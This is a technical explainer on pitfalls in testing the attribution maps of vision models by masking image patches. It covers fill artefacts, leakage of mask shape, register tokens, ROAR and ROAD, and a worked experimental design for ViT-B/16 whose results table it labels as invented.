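If a researcher paints over a pair of sunglasses along their exact outline, a sunglasses-shaped area remains. The model may recognise the outline, and the researcher then wrongly concludes that the prediction didn't depend on the sunglasses. A fill similar to the object's own colour makes this worse, such as black for sunglasses or grey for an obelisk.

To measure the effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared two masks for each image. The first followed the object's outline. They made the second by cutting the first into quarters of 112 by 112 pixels and moving each to the opposite corner. This keeps the mask's area and colour but not the object's shape. It also uncovers part of the object, which raises accuracy with every removal method, so they compared the size of the rise between methods. A small rise suggests that the network was already using the outline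 when the whole object was hidden.

Layer masking had the largest average rise in accuracy, with the lowest accuracy under the object-shaped mask and the highest under the broken one. For sunglasses and obelisks, the rise was much smaller with black or grey fill. For some classes, such as T-shirts, it could be negative, meaning the network did better with the object completely hidden than with part of it visible.

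The mask's colour can also make the network appear to depend on the bird more than it does. Under black masks, the network often mistook the prairie grouse for a black grouse, and the colourful bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. In these cases, covering the bird in black harms classification more than hiding it alone would.

Training on images with grey gaps does not fully solve this problem. A ResNet-50 trained this way tolerated grey fill very well, but it still seemed to use the outline of the gap to recognise classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. Retraining teaches a network to treat grey as missing, but the network can still learn which gap shapes go with which objects.

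Token dropping still leaves information about the mask's shape, although Balasubramanian and Feizi write that it makes a transformer completely insensitive to that shape. Each remaining token carries its position embedding, so the set of visible positions defines the gap. If a dog covers 40 of 196 patches, the other 156 tokens outline the dog, though only as finely as the patch grid allows. No token marks the gap, which may make its shape much harder for the model to use, but nothing in the architecture prevents the model from using it.

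The three standard masks can leave different amounts of shape information even when they hide the same number of patches. A salient mask drawn from a human outline leaves a silhouette that may help the model, so it can understate how much the model relies on the object. A non-salient mask leaves the object against a plain background, with a clearer contour than in the photograph. A random mask has no meaningful outline.

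### How much activation falls on the occluder

If a fill is neutral, the model's internal evidence for its prediction should come mostly from the visible parts of the image. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) examined this in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* by drawing lines across each of 80 ImageNet photographs in one of three colours: black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene.

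They then made maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and kept roughly the highest 20% of values. Their measure is the share of these values that lies on the lines. For ViT-B/16, it was:

| Layer | Black | Object colour | Scene colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 49.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| Middle | 44.0% | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| Final | 65.2% | 56.0% | 57.9% |

The lines had an "occlusion factor" of 0.5, which presumably means they covered half the picture. If so, a map unrelated to the lines would score about 50%. In the early layer, the transformer's maps fell mostly outside the lines when these were in matching colours, but not when they were black. In the final layer, scores were above 50% for all three colours and highest for black.

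These figures cover the 71 photographs that the transformer classified correctly under every colour. The early difference of about 12 points is large compared with the variation between images, which has a standard deviation of about 9 points. The middle layer shows no clear difference, so the effect of the fill depends on the reading layer. For ResNet-101, only 18 photographs qualified, and the three colours differed by less than two points in the final layer. (The ResNet's early figures exactly repeat those for a different measure, which suggests a copying error.)

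A larger share of activation on the lines did not go with more mistakes. ViT-B/16 had the most activation on black lines but was least accurate with scene-coloured ones, though the differences in accuracy were small. The 165 people in the study were also least accurate with scene-coloured lines, at 85.5%, against 87.4% with black lines and 93.0% with no lines. The classical convolutional networks did worst with black lines. A fill that blends into the scene is therefore not safer for every model.

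King and colleagues caution that their measures seem less informative for the transformer than for the ResNet. The maps show the positions whose features support the predicted class, but by the final layer a token's features may come from elsewhere in the image. That would explain how over half of the strongest values could lie on lines that contain none of the object. It also fits Naseer and colleagues' finding that DeiT's attention moved away from black squares in deeper layers, since a token can collect information without receiving much attention.

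### Patches used as workspace

Some tokens seem to replace their own content with information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports such tokens in DINOv2, where a few patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. In the largest model, about 2.4% of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were between 0 and 100. In an image of 196 patches, that would be about five tokens.

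These high-norm tokens appeared mainly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens from DINOv2:

| Task | Normal token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Recognising the type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
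| Recognising the model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

High-norm tokens hold less information than other tokens about their own position and pixels, but often far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store and process global information.

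This makes results from non-salient masking harder to interpret. Masking plain background should remove little useful information, but it may also remove part of the model's workspace. Accuracy may therefore fall even if the background's content is irrelevant.

Masking the same patch at different layers can help show whether its token serves as workspace. In the 40-layer DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15. If the researcher hides a patch of sky at the input, its token has not yet stored anything, and the model may be able to use another patch instead. If the researcher removes the same token before layer 20, the model also loses whatever information that token has collected from the rest of the image. A large effect at layer 20 and a small one at the input would suggest that the token served as workspace and that its pixels hardly mattered.

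*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) gives causal evidence that the workspace matters regardless of its location. In the ViT-B/16 version of OpenCLIP, an image model trained with captions, high-norm tokens appear after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that layer's neurons (single values computed inside the MLP) were consistently very active at these tokens. Setting such neurons to zero cut ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. When the researchers instead moved the neurons' activity to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

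The researchers also moved the high norms onto chosen patches. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes a different word on it, and this happened in 50.5% of the test images. Shifting the high norms to the patches with the writing reduced this to 7.5%, and painting over the writing with its average colour reduced it to 7.6%. Turning a patch's token into workspace thus erased the patch's content about as well as masking it did.

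The model may favour filled patches as workspace, because adjacent black patches are completely redundant. Filling patches could then help the model by providing spare tokens, which token dropping would remove. None of these studies tested this, but counting how many high-norm tokens lie on filled patches would be an easy check.

### A few huge values in a distance

High norms also distort comparisons between intact and masked activations. A high-norm token is a vector with an unusually large norm, while a massive activation is a single value far larger than the others in its vector. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues cite earlier work which found that massive activations in vision transformers act as constant biases in attention, so these activations may be much the same for every image.

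Suppose one of a token's 768 values is 100 in both the intact and the masked run, and the other 767 have a typical size of 1 and are completely unrelated between the runs. The cosine similarity is then about

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+767}=0.93$$

The cosine distance is only 0.07, although masking has changed everything except one value. Without that value, the distance would be about 1.

Euclidean distances can produce the opposite error. If masking moves the workspace from one patch to another, the norm of the first patch's token might drop from 300 to 30, which means a Euclidean distance of at least 270. Even if each of the other 195 patch tokens changes by 5, this token accounts for about 94% of the summed squared change, so a map of the changes would show one bright spot on an empty stretch of lawn.

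### Registers, and which models need them

To remove high-norm patch tokens, Darcet and colleagues train the model with extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. With four registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared from DINOv2, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues get a similar effect without retraining by adding an extra token to a trained model. In both cases, the workspace moves from the patch tokens to the extra tokens, so masking a patch is less likely to remove it.

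Darcet and colleagues found no tokens used as workspace in the original DINO, and among the DINOv2 models they found them only in the three largest sizes. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that DINO has none, but they found them in several small models, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, so size doesn't predict whether a model has them.

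The evidence about what these tokens contain is also less consistent outside DINOv2. In OpenCLIP-B, a high-norm token predicted the image's class more accurately than a normal one (69.5% against 59.2%) and reconstructed the patch's pixels less well, but it predicted the patch's exact position slightly more often (8.2% against 6.8%). In Swin-S, high-norm tokens reconstructed pixels better than normal ones, the opposite of the DINOv2 result. Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% by norm in each model. Every model has a top 2%, so a difference between the groups is meaningful only if their norms are clearly separate.

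Baxevanakis and colleagues found that some patches in DINOv2-L receive a great deal of attention from the class token without having an unusual norm. Checking norms alone would miss these patches, although they can distort a saliency map as badly as high-norm patches can.

The attention maps of the original DINO, which Naseer and colleagues used to rank patches, are free of these artefacts. A researcher who replaced DINO with the newer DINOv2 could find empty background patches near the top of the ranking. The "salient" mask would then hide some of the background and leave part of the object visible. Registers can reduce this risk. LOST, a method that finds objects from a model's features, located them correctly in 35.3% of the images in one PASCAL VOC dataset when it used DINOv2. The rate rose to 55.4% after Darcet and colleagues trained the model with registers. For OpenCLIP, it fell slightly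 with registers, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

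## Controls that separate attribution from artefact, with a worked design

If hiding the salient patches changes a model's output, the loss of their content is only one possible cause. The number of hidden patches, their arrangement, their position in the image and the fill that replaces them could each have a similar effect. A control repeats the experiment with one of these other causes present and the link to the salient content removed. If the effect remains, that cause is enough to explain it.

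### Random masks matched in count and in shape

Masking the same number of random patches tests whether losing that many patches anywhere would have the same effect. *EvalAttAI* (2023) applies this idea to whole attribution maps by normalising their deletion and insertion curves with a random baseline.

A random control should match the salient mask in how its patches are arranged as well as in their number, because salient patches usually lie together and random ones don't. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect of arrangement using masks chosen without reference to the image or the model. One kind removes scattered single pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same area. They trained ResNet-50s on photographs of 200 bird species, using the same kind of mask in training and testing. With half of each image removed, accuracy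 was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for rectangles. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%.

These networks were trained throughout with the same kind of mask, so an unfamiliar fill can't explain the gap. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while masking scattered pixels leaves some of every part visible. Without such training, the order can reverse. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that black squares harmed a standard ResNet-50 more when scattered at random than when they covered the salient patches. Since the bias can go either way, a researcher can't simply correct for it afterwards. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also treats isolated pixels and lost content as separate reasons for a falling score, which make a plain random mask an unfair comparison.

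A shape-matched random mask is the salient mask moved to another place on the grid. Suppose the salient patches form a 7 by 7 square in the middle of a 14 by 14 grid. The square fits in 63 other positions, but all of them overlap the original, by an average of about 25 of the 49 patches. The control therefore hides about half of the salient content on average, so the comparison understates the difference between masking salient patches and masking random ones.

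If the mask wraps around the grid, so that any part that passes the right edge reappears on the left, the average overlap falls to about 12 patches, the same as for scattered random masks. Wrapping can split the square into up to four pieces, but it never lengthens the border between hidden and visible patches.

### Position, ranking, fill and architecture

Photographers tend to centre the object, so moved masks cover the edges of the picture more often than salient masks do. Applying the salient mask of a different photograph tests whether position alone explains the effect. This mask has the shape and position of a typical object but is unrelated to the content of the image being tested. If it has as much effect as the image's own mask, the ranking adds nothing beyond a guess that objects are central.

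Taking the saliency from another model, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids the circularity of masking patches chosen by the tested model's own score drops. A fixed formula can also rank patches without a model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) included one such formula, the Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges. If masking by edge strength has the same effect as masking by saliency, the "salient" patches may matter only because they contain edges.

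Repeating the experiment with black fill, mean-colour fill and token dropping tests whether the effect depends on how the patches are removed. Agreement between the two fills is weak evidence by itself, because both leave a uniform area and keep its tokens in the sequence. Token dropping avoids both problems, but it shifts attention to the remaining tokens. An effect that appears under all three methods is hard to explain as an artefact of any one of them.

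A copy of the model with randomised weights shows how much of the masking effect occurs without training. In an untrained transformer, attention is typically close to uniform, so the class token receives something like an average over all patches. Blacking out a bright object can shift this average more than blacking out a dull background, even though the network can't recognise anything. A difference between salient and random masking in the trained model is therefore evidence of learned features only to the extent that it exceeds the difference in the randomised copy. Hooker and colleagues mention a related check, which measures how much randomising the model's parameters or the training labels changes the attribution map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

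Repeating the experiment at several masking ratios shows whether a result holds at more than one of them. It can also reveal redundant evidence, since the effect may jump at the ratio where the mask hides the last copy. However, the overlap between salient and random masks grows with the ratio. A random mask over 49 of 196 patches hides a quarter of the salient ones on average, and a random mask over 98 hides half. The difference between the effects of the two masks can therefore shrink at high ratios even if the salient patches matter as much as before.

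Every condition should also use the same images. Otherwise the comparison may reflect which images dropped out, as in Nguyen and colleagues' curves, where heavy masking left mostly images with large objects.

### Retraining on masked images

All these controls leave the tested model as it is. Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic one, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which makes masked images normal for the model:

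1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, for example half, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images. Lower accuracy means that the ranking found more of the informative pixels.

A network retrained on images masked with the mean colour learns that this colour carries no information, so the fill should no longer cause errors. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with the fill.

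They also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they began removing uninformative features, which made the wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

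On real photographs, three widely used methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods clearly beat it, both of which combine maps from many noisy copies of the image.

Retraining networks for every method and removal level takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, which makes 450 training runs for ImageNet alone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five levels and three runs per combination. These 120 runs were still too many for ImageNet, so the benchmark covers only CIFAR-10.

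A more basic objection is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose the original recognises boats only by the water around them, and a new network, trained on images with the water removed, learns to recognise the boats themselves and does well. ROAR would then rate the water as unimportant, although the original relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ, and that accuracy may not fall while redundant evidence remains. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model.

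Song and colleagues show that a fall is weaker evidence than this suggests. Suppose an image has two pixels. The first always identifies the class, and the second is noise. An attribution method highlights the first pixel for one model and the second for another, so its maps reveal which model it is explaining. Replacing every map with one that always highlights the first pixel improves the ROAR score, because the informative pixel is always removed. But the new map is the same for every model, so it can't explain any of them.

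The same thing happens with photographs. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which can't add information about the model. Blurring lowered the retrained networks' accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Smoother maps produce more connected masks, which remove more of an object. Across methods, map smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

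ROAR is even less suitable for studying hidden layers. Layer 6 of a retrained network may do something different from layer 6 of the original, so comparing their tokens provides little evidence about the original. For vision transformers with dropped tokens, Jain and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary because it hardly changed how often predictions flipped.

### Estimating hidden pixels from their neighbours

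*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces remove-and-debias (ROAD) because existing tests ranked methods inconsistently and could require prohibitive amounts of computation. ROAD changes the fill for removed pixels and needs no retraining. It estimates each removed pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. Because some neighbours may also be missing, it solves a system of linear equations for all the removed pixels together.

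*IBO* (2024), a study of masking in microscope images, describes this type of fill as

$$\hat{x}=X\hat\beta+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

where X holds the visible values, β̂ the weights and ε the noise. The estimate blends into its surroundings, so the outline of the mask is harder to detect than with black or grey.

A fill that blends in doesn't solve the problem of mask shape. Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, and blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The fill also suits scattered pixels better than whole patches. A scattered pixel usually has visible neighbours, but the middle of a 7 by 7 block of patches is 56 pixels from the nearest visible pixel. Averaging over that distance leaves a smooth smear, which may be about as unlike a vision transformer's training images as a grey square.

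### Separating the removal order from the fill

A test of an attribution map removes image regions in an order set by the map and replaces them with a fill chosen independently of it. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) ranked the same attribution methods in 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most influential regions were removed first and 23 when the least influential were removed first, so someone promoting a new method could probably find a set-up that favours it.

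To explain the disagreement, they first removed regions in random order and measured the area, R, under the curve of the original class's probability. R depends on the model and the removal method but not on any attribution map. The choice of fill affected R more than the size or shape of the regions or the choice of model did.

Let M be the area when the most influential regions go first, and L the area when the least influential go first. A good map has a small M and a large L, and its gains over the random order are

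$$R-M\qquad\text{and}\qquad L-R$$

If a fill disrupts the model so badly that R is 0.2, even a perfect map can gain at most 0.2 on the first measure, but up to 0.8 on the second. With a gentler fill and an R of 0.6, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4. Each measure can therefore separate good maps from bad ones only under some fills. Adding the two gains cancels R:

$$(R-M)+(L-R)=L-M$$

The limit is now 1 for every fill, and a random map scores zero on average. Blücher and colleagues call this the symmetric relevance gain. It reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Consistent rankings could still be wrong, because a bias common to all 40 set-ups would remain, but they make it harder to pick a convenient fill.

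With the same fill and equally fine steps, the insertion score minus the deletion score is exactly L − M. This is because, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, inserting the most important pixels first produces the same masked images as removing the least important first, in reverse order. But many studies use different fills for insertion and deletion. Izadi and colleagues, for example, replace deleted pixels with a constant colour and insert pixels into a blurred image. R then has a different value for each fill and doesn't cancel, so a random map may score well above or below zero. This offset is the same for every method, so it doesn't change their ranking, but a score of 5 points could be no better than chance.

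Blücher and colleagues also report evidence that supports token dropping. In a vision transformer, dropping tokens gave values of R very similar to those from filling the gaps with plausible content generated by a diffusion model. The hidden activations were also similar. Because the two methods work so differently, a common artefact is unlikely to explain the agreement.

### When a method optimises its own test

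Deletion and insertion scores favour attribution methods that build their maps from masked images. Blücher and colleagues estimated this advantage by calculating Shapley values for ResNet-50 with four ways of filling the masked regions, then testing the maps with the same four fills. With negligible exceptions, maps did best when the test used their own fill. In a test that filled regions from the surrounding pixels, matching maps had a symmetric gain of 0.47, and maps made with the mean colour had 0.40. Even without a matching fill, the mean-colour maps scored higher than the best method that uses no masking, which reached 0.35.

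Some methods go further and use the scores as their objective. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce attribution maps by optimising a smooth version of deletion and insertion. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), a method for vision transformers, optimises such scores directly. One would expect it to do very well on them, but in Izadi and colleagues' comparison it usually did not. The table gives insertion minus deletion in percentage points:

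| Model | MDA | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 5.10 | 21.40 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 23.74 | 26.46 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 27.75 | 26.65 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 7.02 | 30.37 |

MDA does worse than Grad-CAM, a much simpler method, on three of the four models. A likely reason is that the test differs in some detail from the version MDA optimised, such as the fill or the number of pixels removed per step. Running MDA with the test's exact settings would show whether this is right. The test score can't settle whether MDA's maps are good, because a high score would mean that the optimisation worked and a low score may only mean that the test used other settings. The comparison also includes no random map, so it is unclear whether 5.10 is better than chance.

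The choice of fill affects results for vision transformers. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared attribution methods on a ViT with 16-pixel patches, using nine fills and 6,000 maps. The ranking of methods by deletion depended too much on the fill to be reliable. The ranking by insertion was somewhat steadier, but it varied more than it did for a ResNet-50.

Comparing maps with the position of the object avoids the circularity. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gradient-based method and evaluates it on four vision transformers with two such measures. One checks whether the highest point of the map lies on the object, and the other calculates what share of the map's total lies inside the object's bounding box. On ViT-B/16, the new method came first on the highest point, with 60.19%, and third on the share inside the box, with 78.60%. AttnLRP, a rival method, came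 second and fourth, with 58.40% and 60.75%. So these measures don't agree on a ranking either. Using them also assumes that the model relies on the object, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

If a masking test is unavoidable, fixing its details in advance makes the result less likely to mislead. For example, *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of an image model that is not a transformer, chose its settings on one set of images and tested them on 1,000 others, with the mean colour as the main fill. It then repeated the test with blur, using the same attribution maps.

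### A design for ViT-B/16

These controls fit into one moderately sized experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to find the layer at which the class token of ViT-B/16 starts to depend more on salient patches than on others. The researcher masks patches at the input, using 1,000 photographs that were not used to choose the experiment's settings, and reads the class token after each of the 12 layers.

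The researcher ranks each photograph's 196 patches by DINO's attention. The salient mask hides the 49 highest-ranked patches, and the non-salient mask hides the 49 lowest-ranked. The 20 random masks are copies of the salient mask shifted to random positions, wrapping at the image edges, so they match it in count and shape. The researcher applies all 22 masks with black fill, mean-colour fill and token dropping. Together with the intact image, that makes 22 × 3 + 1 = 67 runs per photograph, or 67,000 for 1,000 photographs. ROAR, by comparison, would have to process ImageNet's 1.28 million training images many times for every network it trains.

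Let E_{ℓ,r}(S) be the effect of hiding the patches S with removal method r, measured at layer ℓ. It is the cosine distance between the class tokens of the intact and the masked image, divided by the average distance between the class tokens of unrelated photographs at that layer. An effect of 0.3 means that the mask moved the class token 30% as far as switching to an unrelated photograph would. The layer-wise contrast is the salient effect minus the mean effect of the matched random masks:

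$$C_{\ell,r}=E_{\ell,r}(S_{\text{salient}})-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}E_{\ell,r}(S_k)$$

If the salient mask has an effect of 0.31 at layer 9 and the random masks average 0.19, the contrast is 0.12. Averaging over 20 random masks matters because a single one may hide the dog's head by chance. If the effects of random masks on one photograph have a standard deviation of 0.06, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.013.

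The non-salient mask usually has a different shape from the salient one, so a fair comparison needs 20 moved copies of it too, which adds 60 runs per photograph. Repeating the experiment with randomised weights doubles the total number of runs.

### Resampling images and testing 12 layers

The design applies 20 random masks to each of 1,000 photographs. Masks on the same photograph tend to have similar effects, and effects at neighbouring layers also tend to be similar. Treating all 20,000 masks as independent observations could make the margins of error up to √20 ≈ 4.5 times too small.

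The design resamples whole photographs. Each photograph has 36 contrasts, one for every combination of layer and removal method. A program draws 1,000 photographs at random with replacement, keeping each photograph's contrasts together, and averages over the sample. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which photographs were sampled.

Testing 12 layers also raises the risk of a false alarm. If there were no real contrast and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each layer is tested at 0.05/12 ≈ 0.4%. If the contrast varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.22, this correction widens the margin of error from ±0.014 to ±0.020.

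Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because results at neighbouring layers are correlated. The same resampling can provide a less strict margin. In each draw, the program records the largest deviation across the 12 layers, in standard errors, and the 95th percentile of these maxima sets the margin for every layer. Requiring the contrast to appear under all three removal methods needs no further correction, because each added requirement makes the claim harder to support.

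### Reading an invented result

The numbers in this table are invented. Each has a corrected margin of error of ±0.02, and the values for layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 lie between those of their neighbours.

| Reading layer | Black | Mean colour | Tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
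| 6 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

At layers 6 to 12, the contrast is clearly above zero under every removal method. This supports the claim that the class token at these layers depends more on the salient patches than on the same number of patches in the same arrangement elsewhere. The model may still begin to use the object before layer 6, because patch tokens may have been exchanging information about it since layer 1. The contrast also doesn't show whether the salient patches favour the predicted class, because distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Recording the class logit in the same runs would show this.

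At layers 1 to 3, the contrast appears only under black fill. A researcher who used only black fill would have reported that the model picks out the object from the first layer. The other columns suggest that the contrast depends on the black fill, perhaps because the objects are brighter than their surroundings. A contrast near zero in two columns and above zero in a third is not quite enough to conclude this, so the researcher also needs to compute the difference between contrasts for each photograph and test it. At layer 1, the difference between black fill and dropped tokens is 0.08, far more than any plausible margin of error.

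The results for layers 4 and 5 are ambiguous. Both fills produce a contrast and token dropping doesn't, so the effect may depend on having filled tokens in the sequence. Alternatively, token dropping shifts attention to the visible patches, which could be hiding a real dependence. The results support no claim about the content of the patches until evidence from another method, such as a diffusion fill, favours one of these explanations.

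The additional controls could still change the interpretation of the late layers:

| Result at layers 6 to 12 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A contrast with scattered random masks but not with moved copies | The salient mask makes one large hole |
| Another photograph's salient mask has the same effect | Objects tend to be in the same place |
| The same contrast with randomised weights | Pixel differences and the architecture are enough |
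| A contrast below zero under every removal method | Other patches matter more, for their content or because the model stores global information in their high-norm tokens |

### Redundancy and the choice of saliency source

Suppose a photograph shows two similar dogs, and DINO ranks the patches of one above those of the other. The salient mask hides the first dog, but the second remains visible, so the class token hardly changes. The contrast is near zero although the model relies entirely on dogs. More random masks, other fills and a larger sample would all give the same misleading result. A higher masking ratio helps if the second dog comes next in the ranking, but it may not. Detecting redundancy requires hiding combinations of patches, and there are far too many to test them all.

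A contrast of zero could also mean that DINO ranked the wrong patches as most salient. The design compares DINO's ranking with shifted copies of the same mask, so a positive contrast shows only that the ranking beats chance. Another ranking might have produced a contrast twice as large. Testing several saliency sources can reveal a better one but cannot show that it is the best.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids part of this problem by using synthetic pictures of birds. Removing a beak or a wing from the scene itself gives a complete picture of a bird without that part, so no fill is needed. Comparing the model's output with and without each part shows which parts the output depends on, and a saliency source should rank those parts highest. But a source that passes this test may still fail on photographs, where we cannot remove a dog's ear and see what the camera would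 have recorded behind it.
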